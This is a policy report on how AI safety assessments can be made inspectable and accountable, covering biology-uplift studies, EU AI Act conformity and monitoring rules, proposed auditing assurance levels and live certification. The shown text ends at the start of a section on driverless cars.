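# Human-inspectable safety assessments of AI systems and public accountability

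## What a safety assessment is and what makes it inspectable and accountable

A safety assessment of an AI system is a reasoned judgement, backed by evidence, about whether the system and the organisation running it are safe enough for a stated use. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, assess their own products. Government institutes, non-profit laboratories and private firms also assess them, usually with less access. Users, insurers and legislators can rarely look inside the systems, so they depend on what assessors tell them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI still gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts, consumer products or food supply chains.

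An assessment's usefulness to those outsiders depends on when it arrives and what they can do with it. A proactive assessment comes before harm occurs and in time to change a decision. A human-inspectable one lets a competent person trace each conclusion to its evidence and check that evidence. Public accountability is an institutional arrangement in which the developer has a duty to explain itself, in public view, to an outside body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. One of these properties can easily exist without the others. For example, a government laboratory can test a model in secret a month before release, which is proactive but gives the public nothing to inspect.

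### The vocabulary

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for example with a set of virology questions or a simulated break-in to a company network. It supplies one kind of evidence for an assessment. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any measurement or analysis of a system or the company behind it, and reserve "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit checks an organisation's claims or practices against a stated standard, and the auditor has access to the underlying evidence. Certification is a formal statement that a system met a standard when it was examined, and it does not cover later versions.

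The meaning of "assurance" is less settled. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow the term from business accounting, where an audit checks a firm's records and assurance also examines the processes that produced them. They use "audit" for checks that look for violations, mostly after deployment, and "assurance" for work that continues throughout a system's life and aims to improve it. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for both. Continuous assurance means repeated or ongoing checking that keeps a safety conclusion up to date as the system and its use change.

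In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why its system should be acceptably safe for a particular use, and backs each step with evidence. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces that history and criticises AI researchers for adopting the term but little of the method. Engineers begin a safety case at the design stage and continue it until the system is decommissioned, whereas most AI safety cases focus on release. The paper also warns of "paper safety", safety engineers' term for a bureaucratic exercise that approves a safety argument without testing it.

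Any of this work can be first-party, when the developer assesses itself, or third-party, when an outsider does. Kim and colleagues count anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as a third party, which could include an employee from another department. A stricter definition, more useful for accountability, requires the assessor to come from outside the company. Company staff know the system and can see its internals, but they have a stake in the result. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) points out that companies also rarely share the results of internal audits with anyone else. Outsiders have less reason to assess the system favorably, but they often have too little access to find anything.

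Current policy proposals differ over which outsiders should assess AI systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) lists independent audits of particular uses, private organisations that would certify models, a government body that would approve models before release, and outsiders working inside the companies.

### From a claim down to the raw record

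Suppose a developer announces that its new model does not help novices make a pathogen. Researchers have run experiments directly relevant to this claim.

The claim needs an argument before any test can support it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the system cannot cause the harm. A control argument is that the system could cause the harm, but safeguards prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but will not. The developer's claim could rest on any of these, and evidence for one gives little support to another. If the company tested the model with its safety filters on, a low score may show only that the filters worked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that results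 from safeguarded models alone can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypasses the safeguards.

An inability argument, for example, might be that making a pathogen takes practical laboratory skill, and novices with the model do no better in the lab than novices with only the internet, so the model gives them no real help. Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases tend to include too little of this reasoning connecting evidence to claims. In one published framework, they found evidence listed directly under the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument for why the evidence established the claim.

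For the bench comparison, the developer could cite *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model viral reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence.

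The lack of a significant difference is weaker evidence than it seems that the model does not help novices. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval on the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a model that badly hinders novices and with one that more than doubles their chances. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated roughly a 1.4-fold improvement, again with a wide interval (0.74 to 2.62). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps they tracked.

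*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with a different kind of task. Novices worked on biology problems at a computer, some for up to 13 hours, and those with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with the internet alone. The novices with language models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Both studies used models from mid-2025, so neither describes what current models can do. For the invented claim, the studies conflict because the argument depends on which task is the right test. A developer who chooses bench work has some basis for the claim, but anyone who thinks that better answers about virology already count as help will reject it.

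The raw record behind the percentages includes the participants' chat logs and search histories, their attempts at each task, and the verdicts of graders who did not know which group they were grading. In the transcripts, the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but frequently produced wrong DNA sequences and reagents for molecular cloning. Some of the failure was therefore probably due to the mid-2025 models rather than the participants' inexperience, and a later model that gets the sequences right might do better in the same trial.

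### Three depths of inspection

Someone who wants to check the developer's claim can read the reasoning, examine the records, or re-run the test.

Reading the reasoning means following the claim through the argument to the reported results and checking whether each step holds. Anyone can do this if the developer publishes enough and writes plainly. A lay reader who understands a confidence interval can see the weakness in the pathogen claim without special access. Hong and colleagues also registered their main outcome in advance and labelled the pooled analysis as post hoc, so a reader can tell that they did not choose the main measure to suit the result.

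Specialists can learn more from the same public text. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared them with published scores of human experts. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. Even specialists cannot tell from the text alone whether a number is false or whether the company ran a test and left it out.

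Examining the records means reading the transcripts, scoring sheets and logs. In the laboratory trial, people in the internet group might have secretly used AI. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots on the study's computers and asked participants afterwards whether they had used them. Four of the 76 admitted occasional use, and excluding them did not change any conclusions. Zhang and colleagues logged every model call on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. An outsider with the logs could look for signs of undisclosed use directly instead of having to take the researchers' word.

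This is work for independent experts who have permission to see the records. Developers mostly cannot release the records to the public, since a transcript of a novice learning to build a virus might teach other novices to do the same. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI security institute, and print that party's statement in the report. Assessing the company as well as the model requires more records, and Brundage and colleagues include board minutes, approval emails, escalation threads and interviews with staff. Experts can only inspect records that somebody kept, and Verma and colleagues describe an industry in which developers often treat documentation as slow and optional.

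Re-running the test means repeating it under the same conditions or deliberately different ones. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a multiple-choice form of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later gave both models its recommended version, which requires them to pick out every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44% on this version and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have missed this improvement in a potentially dangerous skill.

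Few outsiders are as well placed to rerun an assessment as SecureBio was with its own test. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a highly detailed report may not let others replicate the results, because the developer may have used private models, software or questions. Repeating the laboratory trial would require a biosafety laboratory, about 150 volunteers and another two months. So when an assessment is rerun, an auditor usually does it on the public's behalf, with access that the public cannot have, and reports the results.

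Most outside evaluators today have what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access, meaning they can send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. For the pathogen claim, an auditor would also want a version of the model with few safeguards, since a refusal reveals little about what information the model contains.

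### Before the decision or after the harm

A developer that runs the pathogen trial before release can still delay the model, add filters or restrict who gets it. An inquiry after an outbreak may use the same kind of transcripts to establish what went wrong and who should be held liable, but it cannot undo the release. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found problems that developers fixed before launch. They note that independent scrutiny in many other industries began only after major disasters.

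Good evidence takes time. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. A company deciding that spring whether to release a newer model would have had careful evidence only about older ones. A question-and-answer test is much quicker but reveals less about laboratory work. McCaslin and colleagues describe company teams and outside evaluators working under intense time pressure. Their standard calls for developers to state how long they had to interpret the results before deployment, which lets a reader judge whether the test could have changed the release decision.

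Feakins and colleagues would start the work even earlier. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that test flights are only one step in showing that they are safe. By the same reasoning, a developer worried about pathogens should consider what goes into the training data well before it has a finished model to test.

### Accountability and trust

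Inspection can show that a claim is wrong, but it doesn't oblige anyone to do anything about it. That takes accountability, which Mark Bovens defines in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the pathogen claim, the actor is the developer, and the forum might be a regulator, a court or a parliamentary committee. The forum could ask why the company relied on a bench trial, demand the transcripts, and find the explanation inadequate.

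Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some require only reporting, justification and debate. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of them, even if none follow, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He defines them broadly, to include a fine, a veto over the actor's decision, or the discomfort of having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The forum does not have to impose them itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices often only expose a failing and leave parliament to apply the pressure. Similarly, an AI auditor may have no legal powers but can still form part of an accountability arrangement if somebody with powers reads the findings and acts on them.

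Bovens also holds that accountability is retrospective by nature, since actors account for what they have done. This fits imperfectly with proactive assessment, but the conduct in question can be a decision to release a model, and a forum can call for an explanation of that decision the same week, before anyone has been harmed. Bovens adds that accountability is also about prevention and anticipation.

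Publishing a document does not meet his definition, because a company that posts a report on its website has addressed nobody in particular, and nobody has the standing to question it. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024), guidance from a US Commerce Department agency, takes a similar position that disclosure is valuable mainly to the extent that it contributes to accountability.

Ordinary people can read the reasoning in a safety assessment, but they must rely on others to check the records and re-run the tests. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which public debate tends to confuse. Trust is an attitude that pollsters can measure, while trustworthiness is a fact about the person or institution seeking trust, and is much harder to establish because the untrustworthy have to hide what they are. Bernard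 Madoff's investors trusted him, for example, but he was a fraudster. O'Neill therefore wants people to place both trust and mistrust well, and she thinks an audit is worth having only if it helps them tell who is trustworthy. Surveys of public trust in AI companies cannot establish whether the companies deserve it.

*Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) argues that people need to judge honesty, competence and reliability. Transparency helps with this less than its advocates suppose, because the content it puts in the public domain is often not "accessible, intelligible, or assessable" to people with less time or knowledge. O'Neill's example in the lecture is the medical consent form, which patients sign without understanding and which mainly protects the hospital. A 200-page safety report that few people understand could likewise mainly protect the AI company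 that publishes it.

Publicity can also make evidence less reliable. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* discusses a warning from O'Neill's 2002 Reith Lectures that people who know their words will become public may massage the truth or retreat into bland, evasive statements. This is a reason to let auditors see some unpublished records, since staff may write more frankly in a memo than in a press release. But O'Neill also rejects an arrangement in which professionals get audits and everyone else gets public relations. The public account has to give non-experts something they can use to decide where to place their trust.

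### What developers publish, and what publication leaves open

Frontier developers now publish three main kinds of safety document. A system card, also called a model card or model report, accompanies a new model and describes its properties, test results and known risks. A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches them. A risk report argues from tests and safeguards to an overall conclusion about how much risk the company's systems pose. In the pathogen example, the framework would set the level of biological capability that calls for stronger protection, the system card would report the model's scores, and the risk report would argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

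These documents are useful but have been patchy. Reed and colleagues used the STREAM standard to compare three system cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they chose as among the most detailed then available. Of the standard's 23 criteria, 16 were each met at least in part by one or more companies. No company met the other seven. None gave an example question from its chemical and biological benchmarks, a full account of how it got the model's best performance, or concrete conditions that would have proved its conclusions wrong. Anthropic, for instance, reported a private test of 33 questions about bioweapons without showing one, so a reader could not tell whether the test measured recall of facts or the ability to plan. Newer system cards may have closed some of these gaps.

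Even a perfect score would leave the central problem in place, because STREAM grades the reporting and not the test. Brundage and colleagues observe that readers of public documents can seldom tell whether a company softened or withheld bad results, or whether a finding holds outside the conditions of the test. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions data for its diesel cars, and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Nothing in the AI documents suggests fraud of that kind, but a reader who had only those documents could not tell whether it had occurred.

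Developers cannot simply publish everything, because some details would help an attacker, others are legitimate trade secrets, and many mean nothing without expert interpretation. Verification therefore requires someone with access to the records. According to NTIA, an audit should at minimum confirm a company's claims about its system's performance and limitations and about the company's own controls. However, NTIA also notes a concern about "audit-washing", in which weak criteria let a company pass an audit and present its system as safer than it is.

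## One-off certification and continuous assurance: the EU AI Act and the 2026 frontier auditing proposal

Even an auditor with full access can only vouch for a system as it was when the audit ended. Developers keep changing AI systems after that, and users find new uses for them. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, mainly addresses this by requiring a check before a risky system goes on sale and requiring the seller to monitor it afterward. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, would have outside auditors keep checking the system and downgrade their conclusions when the facts supporting them change.

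### The check before sale

The Act places its heaviest duties on two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first includes systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, hiring and credit scoring. The second includes AI used as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (the company that develops it and markets it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

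Under the EU AI Act, a company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants assesses the tool itself. *Article 43*, in the European Commission's official online edition of the Act, prescribes this "internal control" procedure for every Annex III category except biometrics. The procedure involves no outside body, so nobody outside the company has to read the assessment or the tool's technical file before the tool goes on sale. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the annex, gives the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines the technical file to see whether the tool meets the requirements, and verifies that its design and development process matches the file.

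Biometric systems get somewhat more outside scrutiny. A provider that has fully applied the EU's official technical standards may still assess its own system. If those standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must normally bring in a notified body, an assessment organisation that a national authority has approved. The provider chooses which one. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the government regulator takes the notified body's place.

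AI inside a regulated product goes through the assessment procedure already set by the law for that product, which may or may not involve a notified body. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirmed that a manufacturer need not hire an outside assessor merely because its product contains high-risk AI. It also made the Commission responsible for assessing high-risk systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, when those systems need an outside assessment. The Commission delegates this work to a notified body, which the provider still pays directly.

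For most categories on the Annex III list, then, providers carry out the European conformity assessment themselves, and it has legal force. The Commission may extend outside assessment to these categories, but it must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies to take over.

### The technical file and the "substantial modification"

The provider's technical file is the main document that anyone could inspect. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV*, it opens with the system's purpose, the provider's name and the version, including how that version relates to earlier ones. It also describes the other software, hardware and AI systems that the product interacts with, and includes the provider's plan for monitoring the system after sale.

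Under the amended wording, the file must give national authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess compliance, in a clear and comprehensive form, though smaller companies may use a simplified version. The public has no right to see the file. A provider whose system falls within the Annex III list can avoid the high-risk procedure by concluding that the system poses no significant risk. It must then write down its reasoning before sale, in case an authority asks for it, and register the system in an EU database. EU legislators called this registration crucial for public accountability, but they reduced the information each entry must contain.

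A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. This applies whether the provider sells the modified system to new customers or an existing customer keeps using it. For systems that continue to learn after sale, a change does not count as substantial if the provider described it in the technical file at the outset.

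In the hiring example, the company could let the tool keep learning from new applications without ever repeating the assessment, as long as the tool stayed within limits the company had written down beforehand. It would have to repeat the assessment if it started selling the tool for choosing whom to dismiss. Most updates fall between these cases, such as replacing the language model underneath the tool with a newer one. Whether that affects compliance is a matter of judgement, and the company makes that judgement first, even though it would have to pay for a new assessment.

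### Monitoring and incident reports

After the pre-sale check, the Act's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether it still complies. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. *Recital 155*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, gives timely correction of problems as a reason for this monitoring and mentions the particular risks of systems that continue to learn.

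This is a form of continuous assurance, but the provider gathers the data, analyses it and judges the result. The Omnibus also replaced the common template for monitoring plans that the Commission had been due to impose with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission will publish by September 2027. Companies can therefore fit the plan to their own organisation, but their monitoring will probably be harder to compare.

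Outsiders become involved when there is a serious incident, such as a death, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights. The provider must report it to the national regulator within 15 days, or sooner in severe cases, according to *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a practical guide for software teams. If the organisation using the system cannot reach the provider, or gets no answer within 24 hours, it must report the incident itself, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. The regulator must then take appropriate measures within seven days, under the European Commission's *Article 73*.

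The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) describes early detection of risks and accountability as aims of this reporting duty. An incident report can help prevent further harm, but it comes too late for the first person harmed. It also depends on somebody noticing that the AI system was involved. For instance, a rejected job applicant may never learn that a faulty ranking tool was the reason.

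A regulator that suspects a breach can look well beyond the company's own paperwork. The Omnibus sets out the powers of the EU's AI Office, a part of the Commission that supervises most systems a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff, order access to the system and appoint independent auditors. A company that resists can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance and name the company. This arrangement comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense, but it does not replace routine checking because the scrutiny generally begins with a suspected breach.

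### What applies in December 2026

Most of the high-risk rules do not yet apply. The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the main high-risk duties six days before they were due to start.

| Duty | Original start | Start after the Omnibus | Applies in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model duties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Yes, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
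| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Yes |
| Ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None (new rule) | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | No |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates, and *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, shows the one-year delay for regulated products. Legislators chose the delay because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. Companies would have had to prove compliance without agreed ways of doing so.

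The Omnibus postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, but not the articles on monitoring and incident reporting. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an annotated copy of the law, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of incident reporting. Until the definition of "high-risk" applies, though, those articles appear to have little practical effect.

Systems that reach the market before the new dates stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. A single unit is enough to qualify, so a company that sells one copy of its hiring tool in November 2027 can go on selling the same model for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption gives other providers a reason to keep old designs or to describe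 changes as minor.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models already apply to the companies that build frontier models. Providers must keep technical documentation unless their model is free and open-source and poses no "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find and protect the models against theft. They have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office and national authorities, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* points out.

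The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the details. Signing is voluntary. A signatory with a systemic-risk model agrees to write a safety framework and to send the AI Office a report on the model by the time the model goes on the market. For its most capable models, the signatory must normally update that report at least every six months, and sooner if something undermines the original reasoning. This process is much closer to continuous assurance than the procedure for the hiring tool.

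Signatories also undertake to have independent outside evaluators test their systemic-risk models, unless they can show that the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or that they looked for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exception reflects a real shortage, but it also weakens the duty most in areas where few people have the expertise to evaluate a model.

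The AI Office receives the full framework and report. The public gets summaries, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company prepares the summaries and may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards, so public readers have the same problem as readers of system cards.

European Union legislators described the Code as having limited legal effect and noted that following it does not create a presumption that a company complies with the Act. Companies may still rely on a code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate.

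### Four levels of assurance

Neither the Act's self-assessment nor the Code's outside testing has a standard way to express how far the result can be relied on. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. A level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, so an auditor could in principle find with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

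| Level | Typical access | Duration | Confidence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; chain of thought; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Limited: the auditor takes company statements largely at face value | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Some model internals; training and testing logs; decision records; staff interviews | Months at least | Moderate: can find negligence and selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
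| AAL-3 | All models, including weights; any system, process or decision | Several years | High: can find most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; surprise inspections by several independent teams | Continuous | Very high: designed to catch active deception | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the team had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. An auditor would need AAL-3 to say that the company had carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, because the lower levels don't let the auditor account for the company's computing power. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant for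 readers who assume that the company or country will cheat if it can.

The higher levels also cover more of the company. An audit can correctly assess a flagship chatbot but miss a riskier system elsewhere, such as an internal research model with broader permissions and fewer safeguards. Or the chatbot may be well defended while the servers that store its weights are poorly secured, so a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when a sound check of one part leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole company.

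The 2026 frontier auditing proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Published in January, it described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year. It said AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with heavy investment, and it presented both dates as uncertain. The cost figures are also loose estimates. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI systems or certify products, and that would presumably gain from more auditing. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but the cost figures would be more convincing if they were backed by some completed AAL-2 audits.

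### Matching the check to the claim

One argument for continuous checking is that AI products are easy to change. Without changing the model, a developer can alter the product's behavior by connecting a new tool, relaxing a filter, replacing the software that screens for abuse, or sending some users' questions to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift and think it can make an audit misleading within days or weeks.

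A product can become less safe even if nobody modifies it. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy list changes that tests before deployment tend to miss: the data a system receives may shift, users may adapt to its answers, and people may use it in ways nobody planned. The hiring tool's code could stay the same while the mix of applicants changed, until its rankings were no longer accurate or fair.

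Brundage and colleagues suggest checking different claims at different intervals, because some things change slowly and checking them constantly would be wasteful. Safety culture, governance and general security could get a deep review once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Automated monitoring would cover things that can change quickly, such as a product's settings, its answers and the way people use it. A lead auditor would combine the results.

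If a company claims that its board must approve every dangerous release, an annual review of minutes and interviews can test that claim reasonably well. A claim that its newest model passed a biology test needs a check for each release. An annual visit is almost useless for testing a claim that its filters are working today.

Automated monitoring needs something it can measure. Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating auditing as a statistical problem. An auditor specifies a constraint, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers, and estimates from incomplete data the risk that the system is violating it. American regulation already has a numerical rule of thumb for fairness in hiring, the four-fifths rule, which flags a selection process when one group's success rate falls below 80% of another's, but there is no such number for general safety. Even where numbers exist, people can disagree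 about which to use. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false alarms fell more heavily on Black defendants, and the developer replied that the tool satisfied a different definition of fairness. Both sides could cite the same data, and more frequent monitoring would not have settled which definition to apply.

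### Certificates that can lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification" to keep certificates from remaining in force after their evidence is out of date. Each certificate would list the conditions on which it rests, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers get access. It would also define a material change, one large enough that the earlier conclusion may no longer hold. When such a change occurs, the certificate would get a warning flag or a lower rating until someone has reviewed it. The company would have to tell the auditor about changes in advance. An oversight body could run a public website showing each company's current auditor, policies and latest conclusions.

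The public status would be the most useful part for outsiders. From a live certificate, an insurer could see, for example, that the company had changed the safety settings in March and that the auditor had not yet reviewed the new ones. An ordinary certificate shows only a date, so the insurer has to guess whether anything has happened since.

Continuous assurance has precedents in other fields. Organisations with information-security certificates must maintain their controls and correct weaknesses, and aviation companies must apply to amend their approvals when they change in ways that no longer fit the requirements. But Brundage and colleagues admit that AI is harder, because developers may update a system far more often than manufacturers update other regulated products, and its behaviour can change gradually or in ways that are difficult to see. Financial auditors have working thresholds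 for what counts as material, but nobody has agreed how large a change in an AI system's capabilities should trigger re-certification.

This gap is serious because the whole scheme depends on the trigger. If it is too sensitive, every minor update suspends the certificate and readers learn to ignore the warnings. A trigger that is too lax would leave the certificate valid through significant changes, as an ordinary one would be. The EU's "substantial modification" threshold is hard to set for the same reason. It has the force of law, but it leaves the first judgement to the provider, whereas a live certificate would let an auditor see the change and disagree.

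### How fast a certificate goes stale

In a hypothetical case, an auditor certifies a chatbot on 1 January, assuming that its filter blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. The developer makes ten updates before the next annual audit. Each update has an independent 5% chance of making this assumption false, and nobody fixes a failure before the audit. The chance that the assumption still holds after all ten updates is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that the certificate is wrong by the end of the year.

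Smaller updates don't necessarily reduce the overall risk, since fifty updates with a 1% chance each also give roughly 40%. The assumption that updates fail independently affects the result more. If the same weakness in the developer's process means that either all ten updates break the filter or none does, the figure drops to 5%. If a break in one update rules out a break in any other, it rises to 50%. Real updates probably share some causes of failure, which would put the true figure below 40% for the same 5% risk per update.

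The frequency of checks determines how long a break goes unnoticed. If a break is equally likely at any time between two checks, and the next check always finds it, it goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, or six months with annual checks and about two weeks with monthly ones.

This comparison overstates the benefit of monthly checks, which would usually be quicker and shallower than a full audit. Let *T* be the number of months between checks and *p* the chance that any one check finds an existing break. The average delay is then *T*(1/*p* − 1/2). A monthly check that finds half of existing breaks has an average delay of a month and a half, still far shorter than the six months for a perfect annual audit. If it finds fewer than about 15%, it is slower on average than the annual audit. If it cannot detect a certain kind of break at all, repeating it does not help. Frequent monitoring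 is therefore a poor substitute for occasional deep audits, though it can greatly shorten the delay for problems it can detect.

### The costs of continuous auditing

By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, a company that commissioned a new AAL-1 audit after each of the ten updates would spend $3–6 million a year, about as much as continuous auditing at AAL-3 would cost. It would also struggle to fit ten audits of several weeks each into the year. These sums are small for a frontier developer, but a thirty-person company with a hiring tool could not pay them, and the harm its tool can do would rarely justify the expense.

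Auditors who work with a company for years get to know it well, which helps them notice problems, but they may also come to like the people they are checking or depend on them for income. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An AI auditor might find it hard to stay below that limit because there are so few frontier developers to audit. The paper's remedies include public registers of financial interests, waiting periods before staff move between auditor and company, and, from AAL-3 upwards, payment by someone other than the company. Evaluators embedded in a developer for weeks or months face a milder version of the same problem.

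Even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can cause alarm fatigue. In the invented example, a real break occurs on average once every two years (ten updates a year at 5% each). An automated monitor that checks the chatbot every day and wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of days would produce three or four false alarms a year, or about seven for every real break. Staff who have investigated six false alarms may look less carefully at the next alarm. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to changes, but reducing the number of alarms takes better measurements, or a second, slower check before anyone suspends a certificate.

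Security risk may be the hardest drawback of continuous auditing to control. Continuous auditing creates permanent connections to a developer's most valuable systems that an attacker could use, whereas a one-off auditor's access can end with the audit. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies. They suggest supervised work on company premises, locked-down devices, and secure computing environments where the auditor can run tests without copying the model and the company cannot watch. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such environment, but only with small systems not in commercial use.

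### When one check is enough

A one-off certificate is adequate when the claim is about the past. If an auditor confirms that a company followed its release procedure for a particular model in March, no later update can make that false, though new evidence might show that the auditor was mistaken. Many accountability disputes concern such claims, because a regulator or court wants to know what the company did and knew at the time.

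One-off certification can also be enough when neither the system nor its use changes much. A fixed program inside a single-purpose machine, with no internet connection and no updates, resembles the products for which certification developed. The EU's concession for older systems relies on similar reasoning, but it depends only on whether the design changes. An unchanged design is not enough for the hiring tool, because the applicants change. A sensible certificate would specify which applicants the provider tested the tool on and would expire after a fixed period.

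Low stakes are another reason to accept a single check. Brundage and colleagues think lower assurance levels may be appropriate where an auditor's mistake would do little damage. The same reasoning applies to less frequent checks. A writing assistant that becomes slightly worse at grammar does not need a continuously updated certificate. A frontier model with frequent updates, millions of users and possible uses in cyberattacks meets none of these conditions, so a single certificate for it would need to expire within weeks.

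## Driverless cars: safety data that the public can check

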